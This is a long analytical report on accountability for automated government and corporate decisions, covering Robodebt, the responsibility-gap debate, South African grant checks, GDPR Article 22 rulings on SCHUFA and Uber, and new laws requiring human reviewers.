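People who challenged their debts sometimes won. Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, held that averaging a person's income could not by itself prove a debt. The Department of Human Services recalculated those people's debts but went on averaging everyone else's income. It could do this without public notice because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department used other evidence to reduce her debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method.

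UnitedHealth reversed nearly every nursing-home refusal that was appealed, which had a similar effect. An organisation that reverses its decisions for the few people who appeal can keep applying a bad rule to everyone else. Appeals correct the rule only if somebody must apply the reasoning from one case to all the others.

In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the scheme calculated debts accurately from the available information. Ministers then cited that report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman had received misleading answers from the Department of Social Services, but he had also seen the 2014 advice and decided not to question the method's legality in his report.

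### Repayments and settlements

A second Federal Court case ended the practice. In November 2019 the government settled with Deanna Amato and accepted a declaration that averaged tax data could not establish that she owed a debt. It had announced just before the settlement that it would stop raising debts from averaged data alone.

According to Jones's opinion article *Fearful and forceless*, the government had by then raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people. In 2020 it undertook to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and to cancel what others still owed. It settled a class action that November by agreeing to pay a further A$112 million. Lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence of what officials knew, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

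Refunds could not undo all the harm. Some people first learned of their supposed debts from debt collectors, and families and journalists linked several suicides to the scheme. The Royal Commission's report of July 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### What the inquiries found about individuals

The Royal Commission found that many people had known enough to act. It concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading. InQueensland's *Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion* (2023) reports the Commission's view that she stayed silent because she knew that Morrison wanted the scheme and that the savings depended on averaging. The Commission criticised the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, for playing down her responsibilities. It also found that Alan Tudge, minister for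 human services from 2016 to 2017, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

The commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a chapter that stayed sealed until 2026. One was Morrison, who had since served as prime minister. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the commission referred him for knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled.

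In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate. It said a new inquiry was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. It reconsidered after its inspector criticised the NACC's head for not fully removing himself from a decision involving someone he knew.

The second decision led to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (March 2026), which found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had told colleagues at Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he "knew and intended" that it would. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman, partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first reply.

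The NACC did not refer either official to prosecutors. Both had made damaging admissions to its investigators, but the law prevents a criminal court from using evidence given that way, and the remaining evidence was not strong enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Without this legal protection, witnesses would have had more reason to say as little as possible. The admissions did help the public learn more about what the two officials knew.

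The NACC cleared the other four, including Campbell, Musolino and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. That finding does not rule out other misconduct. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees officials' conduct, had found that Campbell and 11 other current or former officials breached the public service's code. According to AAP's *Grossly disappointing*, the NACC found that Morrison's departments were the reason he failed to see that the advice was misleading. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the decision as clearing him of misleading Cabinet.

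His defence is partly reasonable, because a minister cannot check every legal claim himself. But he had signed a briefing that said the plan needed legislation. When a proposal with almost the same savings said weeks later that no legislation was needed, he had good reason to ask what had changed.

### Reforms up to 2026

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Under it, departments would tell people when they use automation, explain it in plain language, offer a clear route to review and publish the rules so that independent experts could check them. The report also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit such systems.

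The government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle. According to the NACC, the government has carried out those on Cabinet proposals and on how departments answer the Ombudsman. It has moved more slowly on automation. The Vietnamese news outlet Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports that consultation on a framework closed in January 2025, but the government has not said when it will publish a draft. In September 2026 an independent member of parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced a bill that would require agencies to disclose automated decisions, explain them and let people seek review. Parliament has not yet passed it.

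The same article describes a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body. The centre's example is the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the government uses to decide how much home care an older person receives. The centre says the tool often underestimates people's needs and that assessors are not allowed to correct the result. If so, an assessor who visits a woman at home and sees that she can't lift a saucepan may have to give her a level of care he knows is too low.

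### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could fairly answer. Set out in steps, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can foresee its behaviour and has enough control to change it.
2. A learning machine keeps changing its behaviour in response to what it encounters after people start to use it.
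3. Its makers and users therefore cannot fully foresee or control what it will do.
4. So it would be unfair to hold them responsible for some of the harm it causes.
5. The machine is not the kind of thing that can be responsible.
6. So for some of that harm, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

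The first premise is plausible if it requires foreseeing only the general kind of harm, but much less plausible if it requires foreseeing each harm in detail. A man who lets an aggressive dog off its lead in a playground doesn't know which child it will bite, or whether it will bite anyone. He is still responsible if it bites someone, because he could foresee the danger and could have kept the dog on its lead. People who release a machine they know to be unpredictable are in much the same position.

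A defender of Matthias can reply that this makes them responsible for taking a risk, and that some risks are reasonable. If a company tests its machine thoroughly and has good grounds to think it safe, blaming the company when somebody gets hurt anyway seems unfair. The same is true of many accidents with ordinary machines, and the law can make a company pay for an injury without proof that it was careless. This leaves a harm that is nobody's fault, which is less troubling than a harm that nobody has to explain or put right.

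### Did Robodebt have such a gap?

The second premise is false of Robodebt because its formula did not change through learning. The third is also false. Anyone could have found the error in the worked example by hand, and policy advisers had warned in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong. Ministers and senior officials could also have stopped the scheme at any time, as they did within months of the Solicitor-General's advice.

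Responsibility was hard to place because of an older problem, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980 as the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult to say who is responsible for it. Foresight and control can be split between them, as when an in-house lawyer knows that a method is unlawful but cannot stop it, and a minister could stop it but does not know. Matthias's first premise would then excuse both, although together they had the knowledge and power to prevent the harm.

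In Robodebt, some people created this division deliberately. Withnell gave another department false information, and officials left unwelcome legal advice in draft. A person who hides facts from others is responsible for what those others then fail to prevent, and someone who avoids finding out cannot easily plead ignorance. The failure therefore lay with institutions and particular people within them, rather than with an unpredictable machine.

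Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people use "responsibility" for several different things, each of which can be missing while the others are present.

| Kind of gap | What is missing | In Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Investigators found two officials seriously corrupt, but nobody faced prosecution |
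| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain her own part to the people affected | Debt notices didn't explain the calculation, and managers told staff to send people back to the website |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain the decision to a court, parliament or other public body | The Ombudsman received misleading answers, and a full account came only with the Royal Commission |
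| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing the harm is their job, and do it | Lawyers and officials had warnings but let the scheme continue |

Robodebt had a wide accountability gap in 2017 by the broader test of whether anyone has to explain, correct or pay for the harm. A woman with a false debt could get no explanation, and a tribunal's ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The lawsuits and the Royal Commission later closed most of the gap, but the taxpayer paid, and few of the people who had run the scheme bore much of the cost.

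Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object to looking for a single remedy. Software that explains its results would not have helped much with Robodebt, since the people in charge already understood the arithmetic or could easily have learned it. They recommend designing the whole arrangement so that at least one person understands what the system does and accepts responsibility for it. In a benefits agency, that might be an official who has to read the legal advice and the test results and can switch the system off. An official with the title but not the power would only be there to take the blame, like the moral crumple zone in the radiology cases.

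### Where the argument may still hold

Matthias's argument is stronger for a system that learns. Suppose an agency replaces averaging with a model that estimates each person's fortnightly earnings and updates itself every month. Staff test it on 100,000 old files, and it gets 2% wrong. Two years later, some farms change how they report wages, and the model starts producing false debts for fruit pickers. Suppose also that nobody foresaw this and that no reasonable test would have revealed it.

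The agency knew from its own test that about 2,000 people in every 100,000 would receive a wrong result. It couldn't know which people, but it could decide what would happen to them. If it sent debt collectors before anyone had looked at a payslip, it is responsible for that choice, however unpredictable the model was. It may well be unfair, though, to blame anyone for the first few fruit pickers' debts.

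The agency also can't plead ignorance once fruit pickers begin to complain, because it then has evidence of the fault and is responsible for continuing. How soon it finds out depends on whether people can reach somebody who will listen and whether anyone looks for a pattern in the complaints. Newspapers were widely reporting Robodebt's errors by January 2017, and the government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

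The hardest cases would be those in which nobody can recognise an error even afterwards. A false debt is easy to check against payslips, but nobody can check whether a person kept in custody would have reoffended if released. If a learning system made such predictions for reasons that nobody could reconstruct, its users might be unable to explain a decision or discover that it was wrong, and Matthias's gap could last.

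### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa has automated the decision whether to pay a benefit in the first place. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays about eight million poor working-age adults R370 a month. People must apply online, and a computer checks their bank accounts and government databases for other income.

A bank deposit is weak evidence of income. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) gives the example of an unemployed person whose relatives send her money for an aunt's funeral. The check counts the money against her, and nobody asks what it was for. Database records can also be wrong. allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* reports that in 2020 the grants agency rejected 2.1 million applicants because they appeared on an unemployment insurance database. The agency later said that up to 85% of those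 rejections may have been mistaken.

The monthly bank check began in 2022. The government introduced it to keep the grant within a budget for 10.5 million people, but only 5.2 million qualified at first. The government then raised the income limit, and by October about 7.5 million people were receiving the grant.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the online-only process, the bank checks and the flawed database checks were unlawful. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) reports that Judge Leonard Twala concluded the departments had stayed within budget by using procedural barriers to keep out "deserving and qualifying people". The government maintains it was making sure ineligible people did not receive the grant. That aim is legitimate, but it doesn't explain why an applicant should have no chance to account for a deposit.

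The court ordered the government to accept applications in person and raise the income limit in line with the cost of living, and it did not need to decide first which official or programmer was to blame. A court can therefore make a government correct an automated system even when it is unclear who is to blame.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the campaigners who had brought the case argued that the database checks wrongly excluded 33% of people and that the agency rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). If those figures are right, the appeals process corrects very few of the system's mistakes. The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment (allAfrica, *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*). An appeal normally suspends the order under challenge, so applicants still have to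 apply online.

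## Credit scores and driver deactivations under European data protection law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement, such as refusing someone a loan or a benefit. It binds both companies and public bodies. Police forces and criminal courts come under a separate directive, so Article 22 would not cover a bail score or COMPAS.

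Organisations often deny that their software decided anything. A German credit agency argued that it only supplied a score and that banks made the decisions. Uber argued that it had never let a computer alone decide to remove a driver permanently.

### What Article 22 covers

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €8,000 and gets a refusal within seconds. Article 22 applies if her case satisfies three conditions:

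1. There is a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict such things as someone's health, finances, reliability or behaviour. Most of the risk scores in the earlier cases would count as profiling.
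3. It has a legal effect on her, or affects her in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect. Refusing a loan may leave her legal rights as they were, but it can still prevent her from buying the car she needs to get to work.

The second condition causes the most trouble. If a clerk confirms each refusal by pressing a button, the bank can say that a human took part. Regulators and courts therefore ask whether the clerk had the information, competence, time and authority to change the result. The EU's AI Act has separate rules on human oversight.

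Article 22 is worded as a "right" not to be subject to such decisions. In the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held that the article prohibits them whether or not anyone objects. An organisation therefore needs a legal ground before it starts automating such decisions. Under Robodebt, by contrast, an automated debt stood unless the person disproved it.

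### The exceptions and their safeguards

The organisation may automate a decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if the person gives explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the people affected, as a law against tax evasion might.

If an organisation relies on a contract or on consent to automate a decision about a person, that person can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must give people the same rights. The organisation may not base the decision on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly agreed or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. It must also tell the person that it automates the decision and give them "meaningful information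 about the logic involved".

Under these rights, a human gets involved only after the decision, and usually only if the person affected asks. An applicant who can try another bank loses less than a patient who has to leave a nursing home, but in both cases a review helps only those who challenge the first decision.

The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. A bank has to assess an applicant before it lends to her, but people assessed borrowers before they had software, so on a strict reading a bank could hardly ever use the exception. The bank might reply that it gets thousands of applications a day and can't offer cheap loans if staff have to read them all. The European Commission has proposed a change to the law that would largely settle this argument in the bank's favour.

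### The woman with a score of 85.96%

SCHUFA is a private German company that collects data on how people pay their debts and sells credit scores to lenders. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as others in the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her.

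She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. The company told her that her score was 85.96%, according to *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog. It described its method in broad terms but said the factors it used and their weights were trade secrets. COMPAS's makers had withheld the same information from Eric Loomis. SCHUFA added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

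That defence has some merit, because SCHUFA supplies the estimate but the lender's own costs determine the cut-off. Suppose the score means that about 86 of every 100 people like OQ would repay. If a lender earns €1,000 on each repaid loan and loses €10,000 on each default, it would earn €86,000 and lose €140,000 on 100 such borrowers, so it should refuse her. A lender that loses only €5,000 on each default would make a profit of €16,000 and should accept her. The parole board's cut-off similarly depended on how it weighed the two kinds of mistake.

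OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU answered in December 2023, more than five years after her complaint.

### Why the Court treated the score as a decision

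On the first condition, the CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. On the second, nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically. On the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract, producing that score is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

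The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could tell OQ that it had decided nothing and so didn't have to explain the logic behind her score. The bank might have to explain it, but generally couldn't, because it had received the score without the calculation. Any business could then get around Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another refuse the applicant.

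That would have left OQ in the same accountability gap as the prisoner in the parole example. The Court put the duty to explain on the company that had the information. It also made a bank clerk's signature much less useful as a defence, because SCHUFA's score can be an automated decision even if a human at the bank sends the refusal.

The ruling means that when lenders rely strongly on a score, SCHUFA may produce it only under one of the exceptions. It did not ban credit scoring or entitle OQ to a loan. The obvious candidate for an exception was a section of German data protection law that sets conditions for using scores. The Wiesbaden court doubted whether that section was enough, partly because it does not regulate how companies create scores. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

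SCHUFA's duties now depend on how its customers use its scores. Verfassungsblog points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank relies on it alone, but not when another treats it as one factor among several. Yet SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it knows how each customer will use their scores. The commentary suggests treating every credit score as a decision. It cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose a person's score and the main factors that lowered it, however the score is later used. A general duty to explain scores would keep people informed without anyone having to investigate lenders first.

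Reviewing a refusal would still be awkward, because an applicant might have to persuade two companies. An employee at SCHUFA can delete a debt that belongs to someone else but can't grant the loan, and an employee at the bank can take account of the applicant's new job but can't recalculate the score.

### How closely must a lender follow the score?

The Court did not say what percentage of decisions must follow a score before a lender "draws strongly" on it. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, and 200 of them score below its cut-off. The table shows what happens if it lends to some of those 200 anyway.

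| Share of low scores the lender departs from | Low scorers it refuses | Is the score a decision under the ruling? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 of 200 | Almost certainly |
| 30% | 140 of 200 | Arguable |
| 60% | 80 of 200 | Probably not |

A lender that approves 5% of applicants with low scores behaves much like the banks that the Wiesbaden court described. At 30%, a judge would probably want to know how the lender treats everyone else. If it refuses 70% of applicants with low scores and 10% of the others, the score clearly has a large influence, though other facts often outweigh it. At 60%, most applicants with low scores get their loans, so it is hard to argue that the score determines the outcome.

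The answer changes if the percentages describe departures across all 1,000 applicants. A lender that departs from the score in 5% of all cases makes 50 exceptions. If all 50 exceptions are loans to people with low scores, it refuses only 150 of the 200 low scorers. But if all 50 are refusals of people with good scores, perhaps because those applicants have no steady income, it may still refuse every low scorer. Even a lender that departs from the score in 60% of all cases could refuse every low scorer, if its exceptions were all refusals of 600 of the 800 people with good scores. A court should therefore ask what happens to applicants with low scores, because the lender's overall departure rate may not show this.

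It also matters whether a person or a program makes the exceptions. If a second program checks each applicant's income and sometimes overrides SCHUFA's score, the score may no longer be decisive. But the bank's refusal may then rest solely on its own automated processing, in which case the bank would have to comply with Article 22.

As with sentencing scores, comparing people just above and just below the cut-off would give better evidence of the score's influence. SCHUFA can't do this alone because the banks hold the results, but a regulator could ask for them.

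### What a scoring company has to explain

OQ's case established that SCHUFA might have to explain its scores, but did not settle how much it had to reveal. The CJEU addressed that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's finances as too weak.

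The Court held that such a customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. The company may be able to meet its duty by telling her how much the result would have changed with different data.

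A company that uses a simple points table can easily explain an applicant's credit score. It could tell her that two late phone bills took six points off her score, and that one late bill would have taken off three. She could then check whether the second bill was really late. In a model that combines hundreds of facts, the effect of each fact depends on the others, so many different changes might have improved her score. The company could truthfully mention her income and leave out her address, even if her address had counted for more. To contest the result, she needs to know which facts mattered most.

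The Court also limited the trade-secret defence that SCHUFA had used. A company that wants to keep part of its method secret must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that a country may not decide the outcome in advance for every case. A customer may still never see the formula, and an official who reviews it needs enough statistical training to judge it.

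SCHUFA first responded to the 2023 ruling by saying that most of its customers considered its scores important but did not usually base a contract on them alone. That doesn't meet the Court's test, since a bank can draw strongly on a score while also considering other information. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a simpler score, from 100 to 999 points, that people would be able to calculate themselves from 12 criteria. If they can, someone in OQ's position could find a wrong entry without first going to court.

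In February 2024 the German government tried to fix the legal basis by approving a bill that would have expressly regulated the creation of scores as well as their use. The bill would also have barred companies from basing scores on names, addresses, social media data or payments into and out of bank accounts. The governing coalition broke up that November, and the bill lapsed when parliament's term ended early.

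### How Uber's drivers lost their accounts

Credit scoring divides a decision between two companies, whereas Uber both ran the software and controlled the drivers' accounts. Its cases therefore depended on what its own staff did.

A driver whose account Uber deactivates can't earn money through the app. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber's systems suspended some drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Drivers could also lose their accounts for low passenger ratings.

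A driver might cover 14 kilometres instead of nine because the direct road is closed. If the software has no record of the closure, it may flag the extra distance as fraud. This is a broken-leg case, and the driver could explain it in a sentence if someone asked him before blocking his account.

If software is right that a driver is cheating passengers, he may cheat several more before an employee reviews his file. This is the best argument for suspending him first, and it could justify a short suspension followed by a prompt review, though even a short one costs an honest driver money. It does not justify automatic removal for low ratings. An average built up over hundreds of trips hardly changes in a day or two, so an employee has time to read the complaints and hear the driver's side.

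### The Amsterdam rulings on token review

Several drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases. A district court accepted this in 2021.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, holding that human involvement in most of the cases had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and there was no sign that anyone had talked to the drivers before removing them. In a related ruling on the same day, the court ordered Uber to give drivers more information about how its software assigned trips and set fares.

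The court's demand for evidence of a real review seems fair, because only Uber could know how long an employee spent on a file, what she saw and how often she disagreed with the software. A driver cannot prove that an employee in another country never opened his file. If an employer could escape Article 22 by saying that a human had reviewed the decision, it would have little reason to give that person the time or power to change it.

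### The €825 million fine

A second case began in France in 2020, when the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme brought a complaint on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority led the investigation because of Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. It had already fined the company €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

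In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions. It found that Uber had used software alone to suspend drivers for suspected fraud, and to suspend or permanently remove drivers with low ratings. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention". This case is simpler than the one in the Court of Appeal, where employees had at least looked at the files, so other companies can learn little from the fine about how thorough a review has to be.

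Uber denies part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. According to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026), the company made the weaker claim that it no longer removes drivers permanently by software alone. One of the two reports may have paraphrased loosely. Uber's records should show whether an employee approved each removal and what they reviewed before doing so.

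Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That works out to about €6.5 million per driver, but the count of 126 covers only one year and excludes everyone suspended for suspected fraud. Sterling reports that the case concerned incidents from 2018 to 2022. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover in 2025, and the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover for this kind of breach. A fine based on the number of drivers might be too small to matter to such a large company.

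Uber said in August that it would appeal. Large European fines often shrink or disappear after years of appeals, so the company may never pay the full amount. The drivers would not receive the money in any case. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. A driver who lost his account in 2019 may have waited more than seven years without compensation for his lost earnings.

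### The proposal to loosen Article 22

Britain has already replaced the version of Article 22 that it kept after leaving the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU version as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law.

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording, which says that an organisation "may" base a significant decision solely on automated processing, but only where a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that this wording turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions.

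Changing the article's form from "never, except in these three cases" to "only in these three cases" would not in itself allow more automated decisions, because both forms permit the same three cases. The change could still affect how judges read the article, since they tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. People would also lose an expressly stated right.

The proposed change to the contract exception is much more important. Automation could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". It would no longer matter that a bank's staff could have assessed the woman who wanted €8,000. Uber could argue that it has to check for fraud to perform its contracts with drivers, and the regulator could not reject that argument just because employees could do the checking. Both companies would still have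 to offer human review afterwards, because the proposal does not change those safeguards.

There is a reasonable case for the change. In the mid-Atlantic bail courts, most judges made worse predictions than the formula they were overruling, so requiring a human in every decision can make the results less accurate. An applicant might also prefer an answer in seconds, with a person available if something goes wrong. But this works only if people who get a wrong answer know they can ask for a review, and if the reviewer can change the result.

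In March, the member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, dropped the proposal from their first compromise text, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the removal. But in April the government chairing the talks put back a softer version, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The article would keep the prohibition, the right and the three exceptions unchanged. A recital would add that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it.

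That moves the Commission's main change out of the article and into the recitals, the explanatory text. Judges use recitals to interpret an article but can't use them to contradict it. Since "necessary" is open to interpretation, a judge would probably follow a recital that addresses this question. The softer version might therefore give banks much of what the Commission intended, while leaving drivers and borrowers a clearer prohibition to rely on elsewhere.

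*Omnibus VII (Digital)*, a June 2026 note from the Council of the EU, lists the Article 22 amendment and its recital as unchanged from the previous draft. It also acknowledges that the lack of an impact assessment made the whole package harder to examine. Such an assessment could have estimated how many more decisions companies would automate and how many people would ask for a review.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 continues to apply until the new law takes effect.

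## Laws that require a human reviewer, and whether reviewers can do the job

Uber lost its case in Amsterdam partly because it could not show that its reviewers had done more than confirm what its software proposed. Newer laws define reviewers' duties more fully and give them different tasks at different times. Much of the research on people who check machines suggests that reviewers may not do these tasks well.

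Suppose software at a parcel warehouse recommends dismissing a packer because he clocked in late eleven times in three months. His manager spends two minutes on the recommendation and clicks "approve". The packer had taken his daughter to dialysis on nine of those mornings, and an earlier supervisor had agreed by email that he could start at ten. The software can't read that email, and the manager has never seen it.

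### One dismissal in four jurisdictions

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the reviewer must be able to do | When she reviews | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Understand the output, weigh the data and change the result | Before the decision, or afterwards if the person asks | Information Commission |
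| California SB 947 | An employer relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss | Corroborate the output from evidence | Before the employer uses the output | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
| California privacy rules | Software replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Interpret the output, analyse other facts and change the result | Before the decision, or on appeal | Privacy agency and attorney general |
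| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software plays a material part in an adverse decision | Reconsider the decision | Afterwards, if the person asks | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A use on the Act's high-risk list, which includes dismissal | Understand the system's limits, and reject its output or stop it | While the system is in use | National authorities |

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. Two minutes might be enough to spot that the software has confused two workers with the same name, so the result depends on what the manager did in that time.

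### Britain's choice between review and safeguards

Articles 22A to 22D replaced Britain's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Like the EU version, they cover significant decisions, such as a dismissal, if there was "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, explained that phrase in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer must look at the decision while she can still affect it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind its output. She must review the decision about each person, because spot checks leave everyone else's decisions without human review.

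In one ICO example, an HR manager is meaningfully involved because she reviews the clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of an ICO report on recruitment, describes a hiring manager who reads the applications that software has marked green but rubber-stamps the rejection of the red ones after only a glance. The packer's manager is like the HR manager if she opened his attendance record and considered whether it justified dismissal, even though she would still have missed the email. If she read only the recommendation, the employer has automated the dismissal.

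The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy. Most thought their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the ICO found evidence that the software was making the decisions in practice. Managers with many applications were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates.

An automated dismissal can be lawful in Britain, but the employer has to offer much the same safeguards as under the EU's Article 22, including human intervention if the packer asks for it. He could then present the email, though perhaps only after losing his job. The rules are stricter if the decision rests even partly on sensitive data such as health information, and attendance records often include sick leave. The employer would then need either the packer's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that requires the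 decision. So if the software counted sick days, the dismissal's legality could depend on what the manager did in her two minutes of review.

The ICO's guidance was still a draft on 13 November 2026, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed it as forthcoming. The ICO had consulted on it until 29 May (ICO, 2026) and planned to publish the final version in winter 2026. The articles themselves are in force, and the Information Commission can enforce them in the meantime. The Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, a statutory code, which courts would have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

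British police are subject to parallel sections of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which cover only decisions that harm the person. Police may skip the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect doesn't have to request this review and may never learn of it. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations on whether a particular kind of check counts as meaningful human involvement.

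### California's duty to corroborate

California's governor signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review, the act bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on software must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

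The packer's dismissal would break this law if his manager read only the recommendation. But if she also checked the clocking-in data, she would find eleven late arrivals, as the software reported. That check can reveal a miscount but not a fact missing from the data. "Corroborate" also seems the wrong instruction, because she would look for support for a conclusion she has already seen, when the packer needs someone to look for reasons against it.

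Once someone shows that an employer used software in a dismissal, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. This is fair because, as with Uber, only the employer knows what the reviewer did. But the Act doesn't define "primarily relies". If a manager adds a sentence about the packer's attitude, the employer might be able to argue that the software was only one factor.

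The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager three hours at $50 an hour, skipping it saves $150, so the penalty alone deters the employer only if the chance of having to pay it is above 30%. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which would make skipping the review riskier. A second National Law Review article criticises the Act for not letting workers recover lost wages. That article says employees can sue for the penalties on the state's behalf, while the first says only that they may try to. The Act also excludes gig workers, which probably leaves out most people whose work an app controls.

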